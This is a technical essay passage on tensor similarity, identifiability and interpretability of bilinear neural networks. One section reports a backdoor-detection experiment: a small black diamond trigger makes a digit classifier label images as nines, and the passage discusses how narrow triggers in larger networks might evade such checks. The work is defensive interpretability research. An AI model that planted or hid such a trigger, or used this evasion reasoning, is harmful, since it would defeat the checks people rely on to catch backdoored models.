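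Here A and B stand for whole networks. The score is 1 if one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if one is a negative multiple of the other. Reordering a network's hidden units would lower the cosine between the raw weights, but it doesn't change the full tensor, and neither does a change of gauge.

### One pass through both networks

Dooms and colleagues computed Gram matrices within one network, from the output down. Tensor similarity uses Gram matrices that join two different networks, and works from the input up. Call the first network's matrices L, R and D and the second's L', R' and D'. The starting matrix G is the identity, and each layer takes three steps:

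1. Compute four matrix products: LGL'^T, RGR'^T, LGR'^T and RGL'^T.
2. Multiply the first two entry by entry, multiply the last two entry by entry, and add the results.
3. Multiply by D on the left and D'^T on the right. The result is the G for the next layer.

After each layer, the entry of G at (a, b) is the inner product of the tensor for hidden value a of the first network and the tensor for hidden value b of the second. After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal entries is ⟨A, B⟩. Running the same steps on each network paired with itself gives the two norms.

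For example, suppose one layer has the single unit (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and another has the units x₁² and x₂² with output weights 1 and −1. The two straight products, LL'^T and RR'^T, are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their entrywise product is (1, −1). The two crossed products also give (1, −1). The sum is (2, −2), and applying the output weights gives 4. Pairing each layer with itself also gives 4, so the score is 4/√(4 × 4) = 1, which is correct because both layers compute x₁² − x₂². Without the crossed products, which symmetrise the layer, the score would be 0.71.

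The exact formula for step 2 has a factor of ½ that the paper leaves out. The factor cancels in the cosine for a plain stack, but it is needed if the network adds anything else to a layer's output, such as a skip connection.

The running time grows with the cube of the width and linearly with depth. The method never builds a layer's full tensor, so it uses much less memory than ODT. When the width and the number of hidden units are both 4,096, its largest matrices take 67 megabytes each, compared with 275 gigabytes for the layer tensor that ODT needs. The two networks can have different hidden widths, as long as their inputs and outputs match.

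The diagonal entries of the last G also give a separate score for each output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call these slices. In a digit classifier, the slice for class 9 compares only the parts of the two networks that compute the output for 9.

### What the score means for one layer

For a single layer, tensor similarity has a direct meaning in terms of outputs. Let A and B be the symmetric interaction matrices of two outputs, and let the entries of x be independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average product of the two outputs is

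E[(x^T A x)(x^T B x)] = Σ_ijkl A_ij B_kl E[x_i x_j x_k x_l].

Isserlis's theorem says that the average of a product of normal variables with mean 0 is a sum over all ways of pairing them up. Four variables can be paired in three ways, and a pair contributes 1 if its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise:

| Pairing | Contribution |
|---|---|
| i = j and k = l | tr A tr B |
| i = k and j = l | ⟨A, B⟩ |
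| i = l and j = k | ⟨A, B⟩, because B is symmetric |

So E[(x^T A x)(x^T B x)] = 2⟨A, B⟩ + tr A tr B.

The average of x^T A x alone is tr A. Subtracting the product of the two averages leaves 2⟨A, B⟩, which is the covariance of the outputs. The tensor similarity of two one-layer functions without a constant input is therefore exactly the correlation between their outputs on standard normal inputs. (If the layers have a constant input, the product of the two constant terms also enters the score.)

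The correlation can differ from the cosine between the outputs, which most behavioural comparisons use. The functions x₁² and x₂² have tensor similarity 0, but the cosine between their outputs is 1/3 because both are never negative. In an online summary of the paper, the researchers say that the two inner products are equal, and in a footnote they call this "a very tight approximation". The approximation is tight when the traces are small, but a trace can dominate if an output is close to a sum of squares.

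### Three tests on one-layer networks

Most of the experiments used networks with one bilinear layer, so they test the measure where its meaning is clearest.

In the first, on forgetting, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on house-number digits from 0 to 4, then added the digits 5 to 9 one at a time. They later removed 9 from the training data, then put it back. In the slice for class 9, the checkpoints from after the removal resembled those from before the network had seen a 9. Both groups were perpendicular to the checkpoints trained with 9s. This pattern was much weaker in the cosine between raw weights and in CKA, a standard measure of how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs.

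The result is clear but not surprising. Training on data without 9s can only push the score for 9 down, which is probably why the two periods without 9s look alike. Measuring accuracy on 9s could also have revealed the forgetting.

In a more impressive variation, the researchers trained a second network from different starting weights, first on the digits 0 to 8 and then on all ten, and subtracted its earlier tensor from its later one. The difference should contain mostly what the second network learned about 9s. Its similarity to the first network's checkpoints fell after the removal of 9 and recovered when 9 returned. The hidden units of two separately trained networks usually have no obvious correspondence, so comparing raw weights would reveal little.

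The second test was addition modulo 113. The network received two numbers, each written as a vector with a single 1 among 113 entries, and had to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It was trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks trained this way often memorise the training pairs first and only much later learn a rule that works on the rest, which researchers call grokking. Tensor similarity grouped the checkpoints into three blocks: the untrained network, the memorising network and the final solution. The final solution represents numbers as waves of certain frequencies, and tensor similarity also tracked changes in those frequencies during training.

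The third test used the backdoor described earlier, a small black diamond that makes the network label images as nines. The researchers measured how well each comparison separates checkpoints before the backdoor from those after it. Their separation score is the average similarity of two checkpoints on the same side minus the average similarity of two on opposite sides.

| What they compared | Separation score |
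|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for class 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did better than the other two methods that don't need the stamped images, but the raw weights also did fairly well. Checkpoints from one training run probably keep their hidden units in the same order, so the symmetries that usually make weights hard to compare matter less.

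This method for finding backdoors is still limited because it needs an earlier checkpoint that is known to be clean. A separation of 0.24 is also hard to interpret without knowing how far the same amount of ordinary training would move the tensor. Obtaining the class-9 slice is less of a problem, since a network with ten classes has only ten slices to check, although the researchers noticed that class 4 had also changed.

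The score also doesn't show what changed, as the researchers acknowledge. For a one-layer network, a natural next step is to subtract the old interaction matrix for class 9 from the new one and take the eigenvectors of the difference. The eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue is the input of length 1 on which the old and new scores for 9 differ most. If the diamond is the main change, it should be visible in that eigenvector.

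### Two networks with the same function and a score of zero

For a single layer, the score is 1 exactly when the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues state the same guarantee for deeper networks, but it fails with two layers.

Consider two ways of computing x₁²x₂². Network P first computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Network Q first computes x₁² and x₂² and then multiplies them. The recursion compares their first layers and gives

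G = (0, 0),

because x₁x₂ has no interaction matrix entry in common with x₁² or x₂². Everything computed from this G is also zero, so the score is 0 even though the networks give the same output for every input.

This happens because the recursion symmetrises each layer but not the whole tensor. *CP-MLPs* (2026) proves, for tensors of any order, that the output for copies of one input depends only on the fully symmetrised tensor. The tree for P has four nonzero entries, at the positions where each branch receives one 1 and one 2, such as (1, 2, 1, 2). The tree for Q has them at (1, 1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1, 1). Swapping inputs within a branch, or swapping the two branches, never moves an entry from one set of positions to the other. Averaging over all 24 orderings gives both networks the same tensor, with 1/6 at each of six positions, so their score is 1.

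The average over normal inputs also gives 1. Since E[x⁴] = 3 for a standard normal variable, the average product of the outputs is E[x₁⁴x₂⁴] = 9, and each network's average squared output is also 9.

The paper says that layerwise symmetrisation "removes all degrees of freedom related to input permutation symmetry" for networks with the same tree. P and Q are a counterexample, because adding one unused hidden value to P can give it the same tree as Q.

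Worse cases exist. Give both networks the first layer h₁ = x₁x₂, h₂ = x₁², h₃ = x₂², and vary only the second:

| Second layer of one network | Second layer of the other | Are the functions equal? | Layerwise score | Score on normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁² | h₂h₃ | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 2h₁² − h₂h₃ | 2h₂h₃ − h₁² | yes | −0.82 | 1 |
| 2h₁² − h₂h₃ | h₁² − 2h₂h₃ | no, opposite | 0.82 | −1 |

In deep networks, only one direction of the guarantee still holds. If the score is exactly 1, the two trees are proportional, so the functions are too. A score of 0.99 does not guarantee similar functions, because most of both tensors could be a shared part that cancels in the output, while the small remainder differs completely.

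Experiments would have to show how much this matters for trained networks. The last two rows show wasteful ways to compute a simple product, which weight decay should discourage. The first row is more worrying because neither network has a redundant part. Two networks trained from different starting weights could easily end up computing different intermediate quantities, though this is less likely for successive checkpoints of one network.

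Counting dimensions suggests the problem could be large. With many inputs, the fully symmetric tensors account for only about a third of the dimensions available to a two-layer tree after layerwise symmetrisation, and about 1 in 315 of those available to a three-layer tree. A random tensor with the three-layer symmetry would therefore have nearly all its norm in parts that never affect the output. Trained networks are not random tensors, though, and nobody seems to have measured this share for them.

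One can also defend the layerwise score as a measure of whether two networks work in the same way. P and Q compute different intermediate results, so a researcher may well want to distinguish them. But a low score then doesn't show that two networks behave differently.

### The cost of an exact answer

The paper does give a formula for the average product on normal inputs at any depth. For two layers without a constant, the outputs have degree four, so eight variables need pairing, in 105 ways. For fully symmetrised tensors these fall into three groups:

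24⟨A, B⟩ + 72⟨τA, τB⟩ + 9 τ²A τ²B

Here τ sets two input indices equal and sums over them, and τ² does this twice. For x₁²x₂², the three terms are 4, 4 and 1, which add up to the correct 9.

The grouping is valid only if every pairing in a group contributes the same amount, which requires full symmetrisation. With the layerwise tensors of P and Q, the formula gives 0 for their average product, 6 for the average square of P and 57 for the average square of Q, but all three should be 9. Adding the trace terms is therefore not enough to correct the layerwise score.

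The Gaussian measure is not a stricter test of equivalence than full symmetrisation, although the paper calls it stricter than symmetrisation. If the mean squared difference between two polynomials is zero over normally distributed inputs, they are the same polynomial and so have the same fully symmetrised tensor. The two measures can still give different scores when comparing different functions.

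Full symmetrisation would destroy the tree, but there is a more basic obstacle too. A stack with log₂ n layers can multiply n linear functions of its input. Suppose one network computes the product of all l_i·x and another the product of all m_j·x. The inner product of their fully symmetrised tensors is then

perm(M)/n!, where M_ij = l_i·m_j.

The permanent, perm(M), has the same formula as the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that computing it is #P-hard even if M contains only zeros and ones. The average product of N jointly normal variables is a related quantity, the hafnian, which is #P-hard for the same reason. According to *Using Gaussian Boson Samplers to Approximate Gaussian Expectation Problems* (2025), the fastest known algorithm takes about N³ · 2^(N/2) steps. That is only about two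 billion steps for 32 variables, but the output of a four-layer stack is a sum of very many such products.

These results concern networks whose depth can grow. With two layers there are only 105 pairings, many of them equal, so an exact Gaussian score should be feasible to compute for small bilinear stacks. We could then measure directly how much the layerwise score differs from the exact one.

Testing whether two networks are exactly equal is much easier than measuring their similarity. Two different polynomials almost surely disagree at a random point, so in exact arithmetic it is enough to run both networks on one random normal input, whatever their depth. On a real computer, a few inputs and a tolerance for rounding errors would be sensible. This test immediately gives the right answer for P and Q, but it doesn't measure how similar two different functions are.

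### A two-layer language model

The deepest network in the experiments was a language model with two bilinear attention layers, trained on about four billion tokens of text. The researchers saved 101 checkpoints, spaced most closely early in training, and compared every pair. They also tracked how well the model predicted common short sequences of tokens, and this performance kept changing throughout most of training.

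For this model the tensor scores must be layerwise. According to the appendix, full symmetrisation is intractable, and the code uses contraction algorithms like the recursion. Computing the alternative by listing pairings would also be infeasible. Each attention layer has degree five, so two of them give degree 25, and the average product of two such outputs involves about 6 × 10³¹ pairings.

Tensor similarity divided training into several blocks with sharp transitions between them. Four other measures, including the cosine between raw weights, mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues take this as evidence that tensor similarity detects changes the others miss.

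One of the other four measures makes this hard to accept as it stands. It compares the models' outputs on normally distributed inputs, which tensor similarity is supposed to reflect, so it should also have shown the blocks if they were large changes in behaviour on such inputs. The mismatch may arise because the traces dominate the outputs, so that the cosine between them stays high while the correlation changes. The model's final normalisation could also matter. Or the layerwise score may reflect reorganisations inside the network that leave its function nearly the same, as with P and Q. The researchers did not investigate what the transitions correspond to, so the experiment shows that the method can run on a small transformer, but not yet that its blocks are functional.

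### Which inputs should count

Even a perfect score over all inputs may not be the one we want. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that for a language model, most of the measured difference would come from behaviour on random strings. In fact, a standard normal input isn't even a string, because it activates every token in the vocabulary at once, by positive and negative amounts.

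In the network for addition modulo 113, each output has 25,651 possible coefficients, excluding the constant. Of these, 12,656 apply to pairs of different values for the same number, such as "the first number is 5" and "the first number is 8". These cannot both be true, so nearly half of the coefficients have no effect on any valid input, yet they count in the tensor similarity as much as the others.

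One of the researchers replied that covering random strings is desirable. This is a reasonable position for safety, since a backdoor is designed not to show up on ordinary inputs. But tensor similarity only averages over all inputs. If a tensor has a million coefficients of equal size and one changes sign, the score falls from 1 to 0.999998. The diamond was detectable because the network was small and the diamond changed a noticeable part of its tensor. The effect of a narrower trigger in a larger network could be too small to distinguish from harmless differences.

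The researchers also tested whether the choice of distribution matters much. They trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions, and compared pairs of networks by tensor similarity and by the cosine between their outputs on the training distribution. The correlation between these two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one with correlated inputs. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the first three numbers were normally distributed and the last was always −10.

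Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain the exception by noting that the last number is almost never the second-largest, so many weights have little influence on the result. The number's size probably matters too. The coefficient of x₄² adds 100 times its own value to every output, while tensor similarity gives it the same importance as the coefficient of x₁².

The eight successes are weaker evidence than they appear because, with four inputs, almost any distribution exercises every coefficient. Six of the nine distributions are also symmetric about zero, and on those the networks reached only about 50% accuracy or less. A bilinear layer without a constant gives x and −x the same output, but negating four numbers turns the second-largest into the third-largest. The layer can therefore be correct on at most one of x and −x. Text and images resemble the ninth case more than the other eight because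 they leave many combinations of inputs unused.

The second reply to the objection was that the definition allows a different metric, such as one based on the covariance of a dataset. This only requires starting the recursion from the matrix of average products E[x_j x_k] instead of the identity. The change would give the constant −10 its proper importance and account for neighbouring pixels usually being similar.

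It would not fix the addition network. There, the matrix of average products shows that each value occurs once in 113 cases and that two values of the same number never occur together. But the method still treats the inputs as normally distributed, and two normal variables can both be large at the same time even when their average product is zero, so the method still counts the impossible pairs. Excluding them requires the averages of products of four inputs for one layer, eight for two layers and sixteen for three.

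Using all of these averages amounts to comparing the two networks' outputs on the dataset, the method that scored 0.09 on the backdoor. A metric based on covariance lies in between. Which metric is useful may depend on whether the goal is to check a compressed model on a known task or to find behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

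## Whether a deep network's weights determine its features (2025 to 2026)

Tensor similarity can detect that two networks differ, but it doesn't show what either of them computes. Explaining that requires identifying the features that a network builds in one layer and uses in the next. The weights determine every output, but they might not determine these features, for several reasons. Quite different weights might compute the same function. Even for one set of weights, the algebra might not single out any particular directions in a hidden layer. Any directions it does single out might mean nothing to people.

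### When the function fixes the weights

In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose hidden units raise a linear function of their inputs to a fixed power. If the power is two, each hidden layer is a bilinear layer in which L and R are the same. Such a network computes the same function if one reorders the units of a hidden layer, or rescales a unit's input weights and adjusts its output weights to compensate. When the power is two, for example, one can double the input weights and divide the output weights by four. For generic weights, an architecture is globally identifiable if no other change preserves the function, and finitely identifiable if only finitely many sets of weights, apart from these changes, compute the same function.

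These networks have one matrix between successive squarings, while a bilinear stack has two, the D of one layer and the L of the next. Because of the gauge freedom between layers, the function can determine only the product of D and L. The theorems therefore apply to hidden units and do not determine which basis to use for the vector that passes between layers.

For a single hidden layer, Usevich and colleagues apply an existing version of Kruskal's theorem for tensors of any order. With d inputs, H squared units and m outputs, the layer is globally identifiable if

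2 min(d, H) − 2 ≥ 2H − min(m, H).

If there are no more units than inputs, two outputs are enough but one is not, because x₁² + x₂² is also the sum of the squares along any other two perpendicular vectors of length 1.

Deep networks with squared units are finitely identifiable if their widths never increase from one layer to the next and they have at least two outputs. The two-layer digit classifier of Pearce and colleagues has widths 300, 300, 300 and 10, so it would be finitely identifiable if it used squared units.

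An identifiable network can also have layers that widen. A squared layer that follows one of width w can't be identifiable with more than w(w + 1)/2 units, because there are only that many independent quadratics in w variables. If the widths shrink to w and then grow again, the later layers can have up to w(w − 1)/2 units under theorems stronger than Kruskal's. For w = 1,024, these limits are 524,800 and 523,776.

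Language models don't satisfy a different assumption, that the combined map from one layer's hidden units to the next layer's is a generic matrix. In a stack with 3,072 hidden units per layer and 1,024 values passing between layers, this map has rank at most 1,024. A generic matrix of that size has rank 3,072, so the theorems don't apply.

### How the proof reduces depth to single layers

The main result for deep networks is what Usevich and colleagues call the localisation theorem. It checks each hidden layer separately, together with the matrix that reads its outputs. The proof compares two numbers:

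1. Count the weights and subtract one for each hidden unit, because each unit can be rescaled freely. This gives the number of free parameters.
2. Take the derivatives of the polynomial's coefficients with respect to the weights, and find the rank of the resulting matrix. The architecture is finitely identifiable exactly when this rank equals the number of free parameters for generic weights.

The proof needs only one set of weights where the two numbers agree, because a subdeterminant that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere. It chooses weights so that the early layers only pass on powers of m separate variables, x₁^R, …, x_m^R. These powers act as m independent inputs to the next layer, which then behaves like a network with one hidden layer. Induction extends the argument to the whole stack.

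The theorem requires each layer to be finitely identifiable with only m inputs, even if it receives more, where m is the smallest width up to that layer. The smallest width is used because a narrow layer limits how many separate variables can reach later layers.

It would not be enough for each layer to be identifiable with its actual number of inputs. In a network with widths 2, 3, 3 and 1 whose units compute cubes, each hidden layer meets this weaker condition. But the network has 12 free parameters, and its output is a homogeneous polynomial of degree nine in two variables, which has only 10 coefficients, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same function.

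The version of the paper first submitted for review made a stronger claim, that a deep network's weights are unique whenever each layer's are. The final version withdraws the claim and gives a counterexample:

y₁ = (x₁² + x₂²)² and y₂ = (x₁² − x₂²)²

One network squares x₁ and x₂, takes the sum and difference, and squares those. A second network squares x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead, and from these it forms x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. It squares both and uses

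(x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)².

Each layer in both networks is unique when considered on its own, but one network has the intermediate feature x₁² − x₂² and the other has 2x₁x₂. No property of the function is a reason to prefer one feature over the other.

This example works only because the first network's two intermediate features add up to 2x₁² and differ by 2x₂², both multiples of perfect squares. At this size, a second network exists only if some weighted sum of the two features and the difference with the same weights are both multiples of perfect squares. Random weights meet this condition with probability zero. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that all architectures covered by their theorem are globally identifiable.

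Massarenti and Mella (2025), in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties*, prove global identifiability for networks with at least two outputs if a layer of width w uses a power of at least 2w − 1. Even a layer of two units requires a power of at least 3, so the theorem doesn't cover squares. For squared layers of realistic width, we know only that the number of alternatives is finite, though possibly very large.

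Uniqueness also requires that the network have no more hidden units than its function needs. If there is even one spare unit, its input weights can be zero and its output weights can be anything, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function. Usevich and colleagues raise the possibility that a network with hidden widths 4 and 4 could shrink either to 3 and 4 or to 4 and 3, with both results identifiable but incompatible with each other.

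### Two input maps and skip connections

The theorem doesn't cover bilinear layers with separate L and R, because each product unit is a difference of two squares with exactly opposite output weights, which generic weights never have. Those squares aren't unique, so one can hope to recover at most each unit's whole product, its rank-2 block.

The derivative test would still work for small bilinear stacks. One would choose random weights, compute the derivative's rank, and compare it with the number of weights minus the known freedoms (two rescalings per unit and the gauge at each bond). A match at a single choice of weights would prove finite identifiability for that architecture.

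Skip connections make the problem easier, at least in the networks that Dahlgren and colleagues analyse. Each layer multiplies its input x by a square matrix W, squares each entry of the product, and adds the result to x. For generic weights and no biases, the network's function determines each W except for the signs of its rows, at any depth and width. Units can't be reordered because unit i always adds to entry i of x, and they can't be rescaled because the output weight is always 1.

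The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose two such networks compute the same function. In one entry of the output this means

p² + u = q² + v,

where p and q are the last layer's values before squaring, and u and v arrive through the skip connections. If p has degree R, then q, u and v have degree at most R. Rearranging gives

(p − q)(p + q) = v − u.

The highest-degree parts of p and q must agree up to sign, so one factor on the left has degree R. The other factor has no constant term, so if it were nonzero, it would have degree at least 1 and the left side would have degree above R. But the right side has degree at most R, so this factor is zero, which gives q = ±p and u = v. This determines the last layer, and the same argument then applies to the layer before it.

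There are exceptions, some of them simple. If one layer adds α²x₁² to x₂ and the next adds β²x₁² to x₂, with x₁ unchanged in between, the function determines only α² + β². How the weights split this sum between the two layers doesn't affect the output. Training might well produce weights close to such cases.

The networks also lack the output matrix D, and their stream of values starts as the raw input. In a transformer, the embedding and unembedding can absorb a rotation of the stream, so this result doesn't give the residual stream a preferred basis. Separate training runs normally produce slightly different functions, and none of these theorems guarantees that nearly equal functions have similar features.

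### Choosing directions in a hidden layer

Even with the weights in hand, a researcher has to choose which directions to read. The main candidates are:

| Candidate | What remains free | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | order and scale | training may spread one mechanism over many units |
| ODT's singular directions | sign, if the singular values differ | they must be perpendicular |
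| Block terms | the basis inside each block | hard to compute, with no uniqueness theorem for bilinear stacks |

ODT's directions are the easiest to compute and compare, but they depend on the tree as well as the function. ODT would give different directions for the two networks in the counterexample above.

Being perpendicular also has a cost. Suppose the first layer computes

a = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and b = x₃x₄ + x₅x₆,

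and the second computes y₁ = a² and y₂ = b². The features overlap because they share x₃x₄. ODT replaces them with directions proportional to

s = a + b = x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ and t = a − b = x₁x₂ − x₅x₆,

whose squared singular values are 1.5 and 0.5. In these directions the outputs are

y₁ = ¼(s² + 2st + t²) and y₂ = ¼(s² − 2st + t²).

The original description has six terms, two in each feature and one in each output. The new one has eleven. It still has two directions, but both now affect both outputs. A decomposition of the second layer into rank-one terms would recover a and b, because those terms don't have to be perpendicular and Kruskal's condition holds.

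This is a small example of the dense connections that can result from keeping the directions perpendicular. One of the researchers behind tensor similarity pointed out in 2026 that this constraint makes it hard to have both few directions and few connections. The researcher had struggled to find a decomposition with meaningful parts, but thought block-term decomposition came closer than CP or Tucker because components that write to the same output direction probably belong together.

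Block terms would shorten the list of parts, but a large block may be hard to understand. If twenty products write to the same direction, they form a single block, and someone still has to explain its interaction matrix.

### Explanation as compression

A network has many exact algebraic descriptions, and Gauderis and colleagues propose a way to choose between them. They represent a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, with a function assigned to each box. An interpretation gives each box an explanation that people can understand, and these explanations must combine into an explanation of the whole model. Each explanation must also match what its box computes, so a label such as "edge detector" is no use if it only reflects the box's position in the diagram.

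To be faithful, an explanation must contain enough detail to reconstruct each box's function to within a chosen tolerance. If every reconstruction is exact, so is the reconstruction of the whole model, but errors within the tolerance can grow as they pass through later layers. In a four-layer bilinear stack with no constant, making the first layer's output 1% too large makes the final output about 8% too large, because each of the other three layers squares the factor of 1.01.

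A refinement, such as ODT before truncation, replaces the diagram with another that computes the same function. To decide whether a refinement helps, Gauderis and colleagues add the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the functions in the boxes (the representation cost) to the number needed to explain those functions to a particular person (the interpretation cost).

Their example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs that identifies an animal and its colour. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire:

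| Form of the classifier | Representation cost |
|---|---|
| One large matrix | 2,096 bits |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, sharing some hidden values | 1,824 bits |
| The same, but with colour no longer reading the shared values | 1,744 bits |

The last step removes one wire and eight weights, saving 80 bits. It preserves the function only if those eight weights contributed nothing. It also makes the model easier to follow, because the colour output no longer depends on values used for the animal.

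Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest description of an explanation is never longer than the sum of its representation cost and interpretation cost. This is because describing the parts and their wiring is enough to describe the whole, and adding the rule for interpreting them is enough to produce the explanation. A refinement lowers the sum exactly when it reduces the representation cost by more than it increases the interpretation cost.

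An exact refinement leaves the function unchanged, so under their definitions it also leaves the explanation of the whole model unchanged. It only shortens the derivation of that explanation from the parts. This is still useful, because a person can only understand a large model through its parts.

The harder choices still require judgment. Nobody has a formula for the interpretation cost, which depends on what the reader already knows. The representation cost depends on the code. In the example with a and b, a code that uses 8 bits for each nonzero term gives 48 bits for the original features and 88 for ODT's directions. A code that counts every entry, including zeros, gives the same total for both. Researchers can use the framework to state a preference for sparse features precisely, but the preference has to come from outside the framework.

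Gauderis and colleagues also prove that if a code ranks models by how easy they are to interpret, every compression improves the explanation. This is true almost by definition, and the difficult part is finding such a code. They are optimistic because they conjecture that people can understand most of a capable model's important behaviour, since the model exploits regularities that people also use. Their proofs do not depend on this conjecture.

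They also cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function splits into a manageable number of smaller functions with few inputs each. But a computer chip is also built from gates with few inputs, and a list of its gates wouldn't explain the program it is running.

### Is exact algebra enough?

The best argument for starting from exact algebra is that it makes mistakes visible. A researcher can prove that two descriptions are equivalent, or compute how far apart their tensors are, instead of relying on a sample of inputs. Without this, it is hard to tell whether a neat explanation of one layer omits something that a later layer amplifies. Gauderis and colleagues similarly suggest that tensor networks are a promising setting for automating refinement, because it may be possible to compute and optimise both error and complexity efficiently there.

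The argument for using sparsity and data is that every gauge gives an exact description, so exactness can't be used to choose among them, and almost all of them are unreadable. The tensor also gives weight to combinations of inputs that never occur. In language models, Pearce and colleagues got their clearest results only after sparse autoencoders, trained on data, had supplied the output directions.

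Methods based on sparsity also have limitations. Gauderis and colleagues point out that replacing each layer with a sparse substitute hides any structure that spans layers, because each substitute has to match its own layer. If the substitutes only have to match the model's final output, their parts may no longer correspond to anything in the original. Another option is to train a transformer with mostly zero weights from the start, but this doesn't explain existing models.

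Practical experience so far suggests that exact algebra isn't enough to make a network interpretable. In 2026, a researcher who trains tensor transformers, which use bilinear layers and bilinear attention, reported being unable to interpret even one the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. The researcher had found even a single language task and some toy algorithmic tasks very hard to reverse-engineer, despite the architecture's advantages, and concluded that such models can't yet be offered as a safe alternative to ordinary ones.

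This is only weak evidence that the approach will fail, since by one estimate just four or five people were working on it full time. But it does weaken the idea that softmax and ReLU are the main obstacles to understanding language models. The same researcher argues that anyone who can't explain a task in a tensor network is confused about something fundamental, and that it is better to be confused about an object that is easy to analyse. The theorems and decompositions above suggest that the approach lacks a criterion for which of the many exact descriptions to look for. Sparsity and data are currently the best candidates, and researchers can use the algebra to check the results.
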